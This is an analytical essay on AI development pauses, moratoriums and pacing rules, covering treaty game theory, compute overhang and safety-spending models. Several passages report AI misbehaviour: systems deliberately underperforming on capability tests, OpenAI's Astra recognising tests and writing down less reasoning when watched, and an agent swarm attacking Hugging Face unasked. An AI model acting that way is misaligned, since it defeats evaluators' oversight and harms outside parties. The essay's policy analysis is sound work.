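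A regulator must also be able to measure how far the technology has advanced. The most convenient measure for AI is the amount of computation used in training, which MIRI's proposed treaty would limit. But better methods achieve more with the same computation. If efficiency doubled every year, a fixed limit would allow the equivalent of eight times as much computation after three years. Testing what a system can do is more direct, but a developer could make the system perform badly on purpose, or the system might do so itself.

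The guarantee also protects society from what the firm hides, but not from the regulator's own mistakes. Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that the regulator and the firm start with the same beliefs, and that both know how much damage each level of adoption would do if the technology turned out to be bad. In the learning-by-doing example, a regulator who put the chance of harm at 5% when it was 25% would let the whole economy adopt immediately, and a risk-loving firm would do so.

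The case for early trials fails if a single failure can kill everyone. Gans considers harms that society would survive, such as lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks. Gans's trials limit these harms because a harmful technology used in 5% of the economy does 5% of the damage. But if using a superintelligence in even one company could cause human extinction, a small trial would carry the same risk as a full launch for a fraction of the benefit. Nobody would survive to learn from that failure, so only what people learned before the trial would help.

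Developers can still build slightly more capable systems one at a time and learn from failures that are small enough to survive. This works only if the weaker systems' failures reveal how stronger ones will behave, and if developers stop before a failure could be fatal. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, the regulator knows how much damage each level of capability would cause and uses that knowledge to set a ceiling. Nobody knows this about AI, so a real regulator would have to set the ceiling well below its best guess of the right level.

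## What does a pause cost if rivals continue or it never ends?

If one country pauses and its rivals continue, the world loses little, because a rival soon delivers the benefits. Suppose a rival would reach superintelligence a year after the leader would have. In Jones's case of 10% growth, a five-year moratorium in the leading country would then cost the world about 7.7% of income, because the benefits would arrive only one year late. If every country stopped for five years, the loss would be 33%. But a pause that rivals ignore may also add little safety, and if every country pauses, no competitor is left to force the pause to end.

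Bostrom distinguishes three kinds of pause: a leading developer pauses and uses up its lead, one government imposes a moratorium, or many governments agree on a prohibition. He also lists 14 ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm.

### A leader that stops alone

A developer that stops on its own, as OpenAI partly did in September 2026, can stay paused until a competitor catches up. This may take longer than the length of its lead. *Agreements Have a Clock* models a follower that is six months behind and advances partly through its own research and partly by copying what the leader has already worked out. Once the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to copy, so it slows down as it gets closer and takes 12 months to catch up.

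At constant speeds, the catch-up time is

T* = ln(1 + u)/δ,

where δ is the share of the remaining gap that copying closes each month, and u is the speed of copying divided by the speed of the follower's own research when the leader stops. If copying closes 13% of the gap a month and starts out 3.9 times as fast as the follower's own research, T* is about 12 months. Neither the six months nor the 12 is a measurement. The paper takes both from the AI Futures Project and infers that copying supplies about four-fifths of the follower's progress at first. A follower that relied on its own research alone would catch up in six months.

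In this model, if the leader pauses for 12 months and moves its research effort into safety, the chance of a global catastrophe falls from 80% to 29%. But the 29% depends on the assumption that the first country to finish also ends the danger from the other. If the follower still carries on until it finishes too, the same pause cuts the chance only from 99% to 94%.

Slowing down unilaterally can even raise the risk. If the leader caps its own monthly risk while the follower races, the cap slows the leader most in the last and most dangerous stretch, and the follower catches up. The chance of catastrophe then rises from 80% to 97%, still assuming that whoever finishes first ends the danger.

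A leader also has to consider how careful its rival is. Suppose the leader could launch now at a 10% risk of catastrophe or pause and launch at 8%, while the rival would launch at 20%. Pausing lowers the overall risk only if it gives the rival less than a one-in-six chance of launching first. Bostrom notes that if the danger is very clear, a competitor that catches up might agree to stop too, which would extend the pause.

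### A moratorium in one country

A government can keep a moratorium going for much longer than a developer can wait, and Bostrom thinks it is more likely than a developer's pause to continue after it has served its purpose. He thinks this risk is lower if officials adopt the moratorium as a technical measure than if a popular movement against AI brings it about, because such a movement may stigmatise the idea of superintelligence.

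Much of the harm on his list comes from a government's limited reach. Development may move underground or to less cooperative states. An exemption for national security could push it into the military, where there is less outside scrutiny and more interest in destructive uses. Badly designed rules may slow useful applications with paperwork without reducing the real danger. If the pause comes too early, people may decide that it was pointless and refuse to pause later, when a pause would help.

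The AI researcher Nora Belrose makes a similar case in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), part of an online debate that followed the Future of Life Institute's call for a six-month pause. Belrose expects that illegal laboratories in the pausing countries would rent computing power abroad, and that the least cautious researchers would go to work for foreign companies, often without leaving home. Belrose also warns that officials might insist on vetting safety research in case it made AI more capable, and that the pausing countries might be tempted to attack those that continued.

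Supporters of a pause reply that most of these objections describe a failed pause, and that a failed pause does not make racing safe. This is a good answer to anyone who treats Bostrom's list as an argument for developing AI as fast as possible. It is a weaker defence of campaigning for a pause, because campaigners cannot choose which version a legislature passes. Belrose argues that campaigners should judge the pause governments are likely to adopt, which would be neither worldwide nor complete.

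### What happens on the day a pause ends

Overhang is computing power or methods that build up during a pause and allow a sudden jump when it ends. Belrose expects governments to pause only AI software, since chips have many other uses and restricting research on them would be politically harder. The computing power that a dollar buys doubled about every 2.5 years between 2006 and 2021. At that rate, developers could train models with 16 times as much computation for the same money as soon as a ten-year pause ended, or 256 times as much after a twenty-year pause. Existing models would also improve during the pause, because cheaper computation would let them try more ideas and check their own work.

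Belrose thinks almost all the risk of catastrophic misalignment comes from jumps in AI capability, because developers could no longer use one well-tested system to help align a slightly stronger one, and might get only one attempt.

By Belrose's figures, a short pause creates little overhang. The value of chips would improve by only 15% in six months and by 43% in 1.3 years, a pause length that is often optimal in Bostrom's model. But companies can also accumulate chips. *Agreements Have a Clock* assumes that the stock of computing power doubles every six months even during a pause, which would multiply it by six in 1.3 years and by 16 in two. Companies might buy fewer chips if they could not train larger models, though they would still want some to serve customers.

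Some supporters of a pause accept a small overhang in exchange for more time for safety research. They also point out that AI already speeds up AI research, so progress might become abrupt even without a pause. Others say a proper pause would also cover chips and methods. One critic in the discussion of *AI pause will likely backfire* agrees that a fast takeoff is more likely if governments stop development temporarily and then remove all limits. The obvious remedy is to remove them gradually.

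Belrose answers that even then, the computation available for training would grow faster than it would have without a pause. That is true if regulators want to return to the old trend. Doing so within ten years of a ten-year pause would mean doubling the value of legally available computing every 15 months instead of every 30. Regulators could instead avoid a jump by letting the limit rise at the old pace, which would keep AI permanently ten years behind, but developers would still be tempted to cheat by using the spare computing power.

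Belrose also argues that a pause would damage safety research by confining it to weak models. Before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, alignment researchers had no system resembling a general intelligence to test, and Belrose thinks their theories from that period did little good. This objection is strong against an early pause but weaker now, because a pause at the end of 2026 would leave researchers with far more capable systems than GPT-4, the best available when Belrose wrote. The objection also fits Bostrom's preference for pausing late.

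These arguments rest on an optimism about alignment that many supporters of a pause reject. Belrose reasons that training would almost certainly remove a secret plan to do harm, because developers can read and change every connection in an artificial neural network, which nobody can do with a human brain. But developers can read billions of numbers in a network without understanding what they do together.

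### When rivals would rather stop

Critics of a moratorium often say that a country does best to race whatever its rival does. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) show in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that this depends on how bad governments think it would be to lose control of a superintelligence.

In their model, two states each choose to race or pause. A state that wins safely gets a payoff of 1, and the loser gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If the winner raced, there is a 15% chance that it loses control, which costs both states C. If its rival pauses, a state does best to pause too when

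C ≥ [W/(1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × q − 1.

Here s is the chance (85%) that a winner who raced keeps control, q is the rival's chance of winning if both pause, and B measures how much racing improves a state's odds.

Suppose the winner takes everything (W = 1), the states are evenly matched and B is 1.5, as in one of the paper's cases. If both pause, each has a 50% chance of winning, for an expected payoff of 0.5. A state that races alone raises its chance to 82%, for an expected payoff of 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C), where C is how bad losing control would be relative to how good a safe victory would be. A state should therefore pause alongside its rival if it thinks C is at least about 1.6, the point at which the two payoffs are equal.

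Below 1.6, both states race. Between 1.6 and about 8.9, each prefers to pause if it trusts the other to do the same, but races if it expects the other to race. Above 8.9, each would pause even if the other raced. A smaller prize (W) makes pausing easier, and when W is 0.7, the lower threshold falls to 0.8.

When one side has a large lead, the problem is instead getting the laggard to pause. If the leader has a 95% chance of winning when both pause, pausing is its best choice whether or not the laggard pauses. But the laggard can raise its own chance of winning from 5% to 19% by racing while the leader is paused, and it will do so unless C is above about 3.9.

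The model understates the harm of a moratorium. It assumes that two states that both pause still get a superintelligence, with no risk and no delay, so it leaves out the deaths and lost income that occur while people wait. If waiting reduced each state's payoff by a tenth of the value of a safe victory, the threshold would rise from 1.6 to 2.4. Roussel and colleagues, two of whom work at the Future of Life Institute, also argue that governments increasingly fear losing control. Most of their evidence dates from 2023 and 2024, and it includes an American executive order on AI safety that Donald Trump has since revoked.

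### Why an agreement gets harder to keep

Even if both countries want an agreement, each may want to cheat. *Agreements Have a Clock* finds that a 12-month mutual pause cuts the chance of catastrophe to 27%, barely better than the 29% from a pause by the leader alone. But an agreement can last longer, and a two-year mutual pause cuts the chance to 7% and a three-year pause to 2.3%. These figures again assume that the first country to finish ends the danger from the other. Without that assumption, the chance of catastrophe after a two-year mutual pause is 79%.

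While both countries keep to the agreement, the gap between their AI systems stays the same but their computing power grows, so a secret programme would catch up faster the later it started. The follower would need 12 months if it began cheating on the first day, 8.6 months if it began after a year, and 5.7 months if it began after two. The leader would therefore have less time to detect a later programme and respond.

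In the paper's example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 from keeping the agreement, 3.2 from cheating without being caught in time, and 1 from an open race. A country caught cheating in time also gets 1, so a 32% chance of detection is just enough to deter cheating (0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1 ≈ 2.5). As the time for detection shrinks, inspectors have to work harder to maintain that chance. The agreement is worth 1.5 more to each country than a race, so no country will pay more than 1.5 for inspections, and after 18.9 months they cost more than that.

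| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same, verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Inspections cost half as much | 31.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Inspections cost twice as much | Cannot start |
| The follower is still six months behind but has the leader's computing power and copies nothing | Cannot start |

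The payoffs are invented, so the dates do not predict how long a real treaty would last. Still, the AI Futures Project's plan includes a five-year pause, well beyond any date in the table. In this model, a treaty breaks down only because computing power grows, so a treaty that also froze the stock of chips would avoid the problem and would also reduce the overhang.

The result also depends on what cheating can achieve. A follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the paused leader, but the leader still reaches the final level of capability first if it restarts after three years as planned. Cheating therefore benefits the follower only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for instance because it gives a military advantage. A government that considers any breakout intolerable would want far more than a 32% chance of detection.

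### How a temporary pause becomes permanent

Barnett (2023), in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, gives a 10–50% chance that society will impose legal limits that delay advanced AI by more than ten years and have no fixed end date. Governments might ban advanced AI outright or keep extending a pause they meant to be short. They might also set requirements so strict that they amount to a ban. Barnett compares this to American nuclear power, which remains legal but has hardly grown since 1990.

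He expects governments to extend a pause by default because nobody knows how to prove an AI is safe, and a government that demanded proof might wait decades. Overhang would also make people more afraid to lift a pause the longer it lasted, because they would expect a larger jump at the end.

Bostrom adds that leaders may decide to launch advanced AI but keep putting it off. Even leaders who plan consistently may never launch it. If those in power are always fairly young and healthy, waiting a few decades will always be in their interest, and when the date arrives, their successors will also prefer to wait. Competition would usually end such delays, so he worries about them most under a single dominant developer or an international body.

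Barnett's other concern is enforcement. He estimates that 10²⁴ operations might one day be enough to train a human-level AI. MIRI's draft treaty sets its limit at the same number, so a training run it allows could eventually produce what its drafters want to prevent. He cites evidence that the price of computation halves every two to three years, and that better methods halve the computation needed for a given result in computer vision about every nine months. If both trends applied to advanced AI for ten years, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $6,000. Governments would have to police research ideas as well as chips, and he concludes that a pause of more than a few decades would probably require a global police state.

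One supporter of a pause replies that countries would abandon the pause before accepting such surveillance, so a pause adds little to the risk of tyranny. Others note that governments already control nuclear and chemical weapons without a world police state. Barnett answers that about 26% of the world's people live in closed autocracies. That makes tyranny within a country plausible, but it does not show that rival states would jointly impose tyranny to stop AI. The comparison with nuclear weapons holds only while dangerous AI needs huge data centres and cannot run on ordinary computers.

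The two fears are also partly incompatible. If a pause requires a police state and countries refuse to build one, the pause will collapse rather than become permanent.

The chance that a pause becomes permanent matters most to people who expect enormous benefits from AI at moderate risk. Suppose a pause would cut the risk of a catastrophic launch from 20% to 10%. With Bostrom's figures of 1,400 years of life after a successful launch and 40 years without one, and ignoring deaths during the pause, the pause is worthwhile only if the chance that it never ends is below about 11%. If success would add just 20 years to the 40, that limit rises to 43%. If the pause would instead cut the risk from 95% to 50%, the limit is 95%, even with the 1,400 years.

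### Two moratoriums that ended differently

In July 1974, a group of biologists led by Paul Berg asked their colleagues to hold off on certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. In February 1975, about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter containment for more dangerous experiments. The halt lasted about seven months, or two years if counted until the US National Institutes of Health issued detailed rules in 1976. American regulators approved the first medicine made with recombinant DNA, human insulin, in 1982. Even if the halt delayed this insulin by its full length, the delay was at most two years, and most diabetics could use animal insulin in the meantime.

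AI resembles this case only in part. The biologists also faced a danger that nobody had yet observed, and they stopped before there was an accident. But few laboratories could do the experiments, no large industry depended on the work, and governments were not racing to finish first. The biologists could replace the halt with graded precautions because they could contain a microbe in a sealed room and weaken it so that it would die outside. That is harder to do with AI when nobody knows how to contain a superintelligence.

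Germany's nuclear phase-out shows how a short pause can become permanent. In March 2011, after the Fukushima accident, the government shut its oldest reactors for what it said would be three months. That summer, parliament voted to close those reactors for good and phase out the rest, and the last three shut in April 2023. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2022) found that coal and imports replaced most of the lost electricity. It estimated the cost to society at €3–8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution. A 2019 draft had estimated about 1,100 extra deaths and a cost of $12 billion a year.

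The moratorium was one cause of the phase-out among others. Germany had already passed a phase-out law in 2002, though the government had extended the reactors' lives only months before Fukushima. No rival stood to gain a decisive advantage from keeping its own reactors, so Germany faced little outside pressure to reverse course. A country that paused AI on its own would face much more pressure, but a worldwide ban would remove it. The losses from closing working reactors are also easier to measure than those from delaying medicines nobody has invented.

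The German nuclear moratorium most closely resembles an AI pause in how people see the harms. A nuclear accident is vivid, while deaths from coal smoke are scattered and anonymous, as deaths from a delayed cure would be. Technical reassurance was also not enough to end the moratorium. A safety review that spring found German reactors better protected against flooding and power failure than Fukushima's had been, but the government closed them anyway.

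## What lies between a ban and full speed?

Governments could forbid general superintelligence but allow specialised AI and wider use of existing models. They could slow the development of general AI without stopping it. Or they could leave its speed alone and spend far more on making it safe. These policies give up different benefits and leave different dangers. OpenAI and Anthropic tried some of these policies on a small scale in 2026, when they held back some of their own models.

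### Specialised AI

Yudkowsky thinks narrow medical AI could supply some of the cures that would be lost under a ban on superintelligence, and some evidence supports this. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system, has predicted the shapes of about 200 million proteins, when working out a single one in a laboratory could take months or years. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, breast screening with an image-reading system found 29% more cancers than ordinary screening and reduced radiologists' reading by 44%. Neither system has the general abilities it would need to turn against its makers.

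But AlphaFold learned from roughly 170,000 protein structures that biologists had measured over half a century. Nobody has a comparable collection of treatments that slow human ageing. To find such a treatment, an AI would probably have to choose experiments, interpret surprising results and change its plans. An AI that could do this across all of biology would be close to the general system that the ban targets. Specialised AI may well bring better diagnosis and more candidate drugs, but it is unlikely to deliver the centuries of extra life in Bostrom's model.

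The boundary is also hard to write into law. MIRI's draft treaty would limit each training run to 10²⁴ operations. AlphaFold 2 used about 3 × 10²¹, far below the limit. But ESM3, a 2024 model for designing proteins, used slightly more than 10²⁴, and Evo 2, a 2025 model of DNA, used about twice as much. Neither is a step towards superintelligence, but training either would require an exemption.

Specialised systems can be dangerous too. In 2025, researchers used Evo models to design working viruses that infect bacteria. Evo's developers had left viruses that infect people out of the training data, but another developer could skip that precaution. In his introduction to Fist and Khan's *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, the economics writer Noah Smith sees a substantial chance that AI-designed viruses will kill most people within a decade or two. A ban on general superintelligence would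 remove the risk of a superintelligence using such viruses, but terrorists could still use them.

### Keeping today's models but training no better ones

Another approach stops the training of stronger models and leaves existing ones in use. In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed a "hardwired pause" of perhaps ten years. Manufacturers would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make inference-only chips, which can run approved models but are of no practical use for training new ones. Wesley Holliday, one of the researchers, explains in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that these chips would restrict the operations that training requires.

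The plan relies on bottlenecks in the chip supply chain. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits on chips, and it depends on mirrors from a single German firm. Inspectors might never notice someone training a small model on one computer, but going far beyond OpenAI's Astra would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, according to *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, written by members of the group in Mint. They would also phase out the training chips already in use, but suggest keeping some in internationally governed "scientific preserves." Larger medical models would presumably depend on these preserves.

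A hardwired pause would not remove the dangers of existing models. In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that act on their own) attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test without being asked. Regulators could refuse to approve a model that behaved like this, but people would then lose its benefits.

How much people would gain from existing models is uncertain. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) asserts that today's models could still transform science, medicine and the economy. Semafor's *View* predicts that they would drive years of innovation and growth even if frontier development stopped today, given enough data centres. Neither offers an estimate. In Jones's case of 10% growth, a one-year halt would reduce income by 4.9% rather than 7.7% if existing models supported 5% growth during the halt. They would help less in a long halt,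 because businesses would eventually run out of new uses. If growth fell back to 2% after five years, a ten-year halt would cost 48% of income, compared with 55% if existing models added nothing.

Slow adoption, like slow drug trials, reduces the benefits lost to a halt only if there is a backlog. For adoption, that means unfinished projects that use current models. Firms took decades to reorganise their work around electricity and computers, so the backlog is probably large in most industries. It is smaller in software. Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic's model Claude writes more than 80% of the code merged into the company's systems.

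### The case for slowing down

In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter calling for the ability to pace AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. The signatories are worried about recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI helps to build the next. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter.

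*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, takes a similarly cautious position. The researchers find evidence that companies are moving quickly towards fully automated AI research, but are less sure how much this would speed up AI or how dangerous it would be. They want the government to define in advance the point at which automated research poses severe risks. Companies that passed it would get incentives to move resources from the riskiest research into safety or the spread of existing AI. The researchers are not certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh the costs, partly because governments might regulate badly.

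In his September essay, Amodei argues for starting now because AI has been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and because the attack on Hugging Face showed what a swarm of agents can do. He worries that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the danger from them. Researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, so he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Bostrom gives much the same reason for pausing late, but neither can say how much risk a year of research would remove.

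Amodei, who does not want to stop training, proposes three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, which may require exemptions from antitrust law. The third step is an agreement with authoritarian governments, including China's. He also suggests checkpoints, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*. Much like under an adaptive speed limit, a model that reached a set capability would need evidence of particular safety properties before it could advance further.

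The heads of rival companies agreed more readily than governments did. OpenAI's Sam Altman said he shared Amodei's view that "we need to pace the frontier", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Donald Trump refused to slow down and that Beijing dismissed the idea as a "Cold War playbook".

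### Fourteen days or ninety

In his November essay, Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and outlines a law with five parts: risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and measures to pace the frontier as a whole. Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days after training a significantly more capable model before using it to improve future models, and a government agency could extend the wait. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself, with an exemption for safety work.

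Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day wait absurdly short. He compares the AI race to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the only sensible thing is to stop the car. He supposes that six more generations of Claude would take AI beyond human control, in which case six 14-day waits would give humanity 84 extra days. By his method, waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, close to the extra year or two that Amodei wants.

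Even these figures may overstate the effect of a wait, because Häggström assumes that no progress happens during one. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. If barring researchers from using the newest model removed all of that help, a 14-day wait would set research back by about a week, and a 90-day wait by about six weeks. The real delay would be shorter, since researchers could still use the previous model. A wait would delay research much more if AI came to do nearly all of it.

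### Four ways to set the pace

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* offers four options that the United States could adopt without China. The paper describes the ideas as about a week's work, with revisions expected. It proposes starting with the first option as a stopgap, moving to the second or third, and eventually adopting the fourth.

| Rule for each frontier company | What it keeps | Main weakness |
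|---|---|---|
| Use all computing power to serve customers | Existing models, with more capacity to run them | Leaves no computing power for safety research |
| Use at least 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research | Existing models, safety research and slow progress | Gains most of its time before AI is very dangerous |
| Use only models that finished training at least nine months ago for AI research | Every new model, for all other uses | Auditors must decide what counts as AI research |
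| Cause no more than 1% existential risk a month | Any progress that assessors consider safe | Depends on the assessors' judgement |

The second rule would make companies publish nearly all of the safety research it requires. Auditors would then not have to decide what counts as safety work, since a company that secretly used the 25% to make its models more capable would be making discoveries that all its competitors could use. However, companies may keep their best methods out of these experiments, which would make the research less relevant to their newest models.

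A fixed share of computing power would cause most of its delay too early. Suppose the first half of the progress to superhuman AI would take a year and the second half two months. Halving the speed would add a year to the first half but only two months to the second, when the systems are most dangerous and most able to help with safety research. The nine-month rule works better because it barely slows research while AI contributes little, and slows it more as AI contributes more. People who doubt that AI will soon improve itself rapidly should therefore find this rule easy to accept.

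The fourth rule targets the risk itself, so a company could move quickly if its systems were safe. It would also reward precautions other than delay, such as a safer but less efficient design. The AI Futures Project supposes that going at full speed from fully automated coding to AI that outperforms top experts would take a year and a half and carry a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. It thinks regulation could lower this chance to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. It translates the 40% into a risk of about 1% a month for each of three frontier companies.

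That conversion works only if the dangerous period is short. If three companies each run a 1% monthly risk of catastrophe, the cumulative risk reaches 40% after about 17 months. If regulation stretched the period from 18 months to 30, the total would reach 59%, and keeping it to 40% would require a limit of nearly 0.6% a month per company. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) tests whether a regulator can limit both the risk and the delay. American aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. A risk of 1% a month is about 14,000 times that hourly limit, and the failure would be far worse than a plane crash.

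A 40% chance of takeover is attractive only to someone who thinks the alternative is 75%, and supporters of a ban think stopping is another option. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei never explains why he believes AI can be built safely, or how Anthropic would find out if it couldn't. He also wants Amodei to say whether a pause would be desirable if every country joined. This is a fair question, because Amodei's fear of authoritarian states applies only to a pause that those states ignore.

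Accelerationists have more reason to object to the fourth rule than to the other three. Le Pogam fears officials with the power to shut down AI, and relying on risk estimates would give assessors and officials wide discretion. The AI Futures Project concedes that a hostile government could use such estimates to punish a company it disliked, and that companies would press assessors to call their systems safe. A rule about shares of computing power is cruder, but it treats every company alike and makes corruption easier to detect. It also leaves most of the machines serving customers, so people would keep current services and mainly have to wait longer for better ones.

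The objection about China looks weaker than it did a year ago. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind, and that they would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models. Limiting American companies' computing power or their use of AI in research would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it. If companies kept developing models but released them later, the lead might not shrink at all, because Chinese developers would have less to copy. However, delaying release would not slow development inside the lab, where an AI could first escape control.

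### How much safety is worth buying?

Spending more on safety would not delay advanced AI or its benefits. In a 2025 paper on existential risk, Jones asks how much spending the danger justifies. At the usual value of $10 million for a statistical life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person. This is more than annual output per person, about $85,000. But the payment protects decades of life, so people could spread it over 20 years, at $5,000 a year, or about 6% of output.

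Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of a year's output in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. He claims only that societies make large sacrifices to avoid risks of this size, not that this was the right amount.

The $100,000 figure assumes that the money would remove the whole risk, which no safety programme can guarantee. In Jones's baseline case, AI carries a one-time extinction risk of 1% that arrives in ten years. Safety spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending an entire year's output would remove a quarter of it. Under those assumptions, optimal spending in the model is 15.8% of output every year for ten years, even with no weight on future generations.

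Nobody knows the right assumptions, so Jones ran the model 10 million times with random values, including a risk anywhere from zero to 2%. About 65% of the runs justified spending at least 1% of output a year, while 33% justified spending nothing, because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. In the model, the first dollar of safety spending is worthwhile when

ξ × T × W > 1.

Here ξ is the share of the removable risk that a year's output would eliminate, T is the number of years of spending, and W is the value of removing all the removable risk, measured in years of output. In the baseline, W is 0.6, so the left side is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. Because 3 is well above 1, most changes to the assumptions still leave room for substantial spending.

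However, Jones's January 2025 draft appears to count the benefits of ten years of spending but the cost of only one. It estimates that removing all of the removable risk is worth 60% of one year's output. Spending 15.8% of output a year for ten years would cost 158% of one year's output and remove only about two-thirds of that risk. If the cost of every year is counted, T drops out of the condition, the left side falls to about 0.3 (0.4 without rounding), and the baseline justifies no spending. By a rough recalculation, only about one run in eight would then justify spending 1% of output. The abstract of the later National Bureau of Economic Research version still includes the conclusion about 1%.

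That conclusion still holds if the risk is larger. With the full cost included and the other baseline assumptions unchanged, spending 1% of output a year is worthwhile once the risk exceeds about 2.6%. At a risk of 10%, the median answer in the latest AI Impacts survey, optimal spending in the corrected model is again 15.8% of output. So someone who shares the typical AI researcher's view of the danger should still favour very large spending, but the model doesn't justify it for someone who thinks the risk is 1%.

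One per cent of American output is nearly $300 billion a year, and there may not be enough good researchers or projects to spend it on. Money can buy computing power and attract scientists from other fields, but some experiments and inspections take time regardless of funding. Spending alone also would not stop a company from launching before the research is finished. The AI Futures Project's second rule has an advantage here because it would fund safety research and slow development at the same time.

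### What OpenAI and Anthropic held back in 2026

In August 2026, OpenAI paused its largest training run for a few weeks after finding that Astra was extremely good at hacking. It used the time to tighten security and run more safety tests, then resumed. Rodriguez reports that Astra recognised about half of the tests as tests, and wrote down much less of its reasoning when it was told that someone was reading. The testers told OpenAI that they could not tell whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. The pause gave researchers more time, but their methods were not good enough to settle whether it was safe. OpenAI's second pause, in September, covered most of its capable models.

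Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June. Amodei later wrote that this had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. In the autumn, Anthropic postponed the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next frontier model from November to January. It has also delayed full internal use of one frontier model and paused general release of new ones until it can detect misuse better.

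Anthropic has used the delay for safety work. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues and set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. It is also moving more than 100 employees to safety projects, in addition to dozens already moved, most of whom came from the teams that make its models more capable. This resembles what Fist and Khan's group recommends, although Anthropic chose the timing itself and had no official threshold to meet.

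Customers have lost little so far. The delay does not affect Anthropic's current models, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026), and the company released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Its shares rose by 7–8% on the morning that Amodei announced the delay, but the rise is a poor measure of what the delay will cost the company, because Anthropic joined a major share index the same day and many funds had to buy the stock. Amodei calls six weeks a substantial delay, since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic loses customers because of the delay, the loss will show only in 2027, when the next model arrives late.

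The cost to everyone else is probably smaller still. If all AI progress had stopped for six weeks, income in Jones's 10% growth scenario would be about 0.9% lower for as long as the fast growth lasted. But Google kept releasing models, so the true loss is a fraction of that. For the same reason, a six-week delay at one company can't have lowered the risk from the whole industry much.

Outsiders also have trouble checking that these pauses happen as described. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training begins. It still believes there was some delay, because Anthropic had mentioned one of more than a month in its share-offering prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. METR's evaluators now work with the company and could in principle confirm the dates, but Mowshowitz says the laboratories have not given evaluators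 the promised full employee-like access. Amodei says the delay will continue past January if Anthropic is not satisfied with its progress on safety, which Anthropic alone will judge.

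## Can a limit on risk and a limit on delay both be kept?

A government that controls the pace of AI development may want to promise that the chance of catastrophe in any month will stay below a set level, and that development will not fall so far behind schedule that a rival takes the lead. In a November 2026 working paper, the economist Li Gan works out when a regulator can keep both promises. This depends on safety productivity, which is how much a given amount of safety research lowers the risk. A short delay makes AI much safer if safety productivity is high, but meeting the same limit on risk can take years if it is low. The regulator has to write the rules before anyone knows how productive the research will be.

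### The laboratory and its two limits

Gan starts from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. In it, AI development at full speed takes 18 months to get from fully automated coding to AI that outperforms top experts, with a 75% chance of an AI takeover. The group offered these numbers "for the sake of example" and says it is highly uncertain about them.

The laboratory's computing power doubles every six months. At full speed, it uses 50% of that power to make models more capable, 5% to do safety research and 45% to serve customers. Because its models speed up its research, it covers the upper half of the capability range in the last three months, which is also when three-quarters of the danger falls. The hazard rises from about 0.005 a month at the start to 1.2 a month at the end. At that final rate, a catastrophe within one month would be about 70% likely.

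The regulator caps the hazard at 0.0492 a month for three companies together, or about 1.6% a month each. At full speed the hazard passes this cap after 13 months. The regulator also promises that no level of capability will arrive more than 12 months late, about the time a rival would need to catch up with a leader that stopped. The whole period can therefore last up to 30 months. The model represents the rival only by the 12-month limit, and the rival never reacts to what the laboratory does.

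When safety research gets its usual 5% of computing power, a month of it removes 8.3% of all later hazard. Gan calls this rate the "fitted productivity" because it comes from fitting the model to the AI Futures Project's judgement that regulation could cut the risk to about 40%. Extra computing power has diminishing returns, so giving safety research all the computing power, 20 times its usual share, speeds up learning only 2.74 times.

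### Why safety research needs at least 17 months

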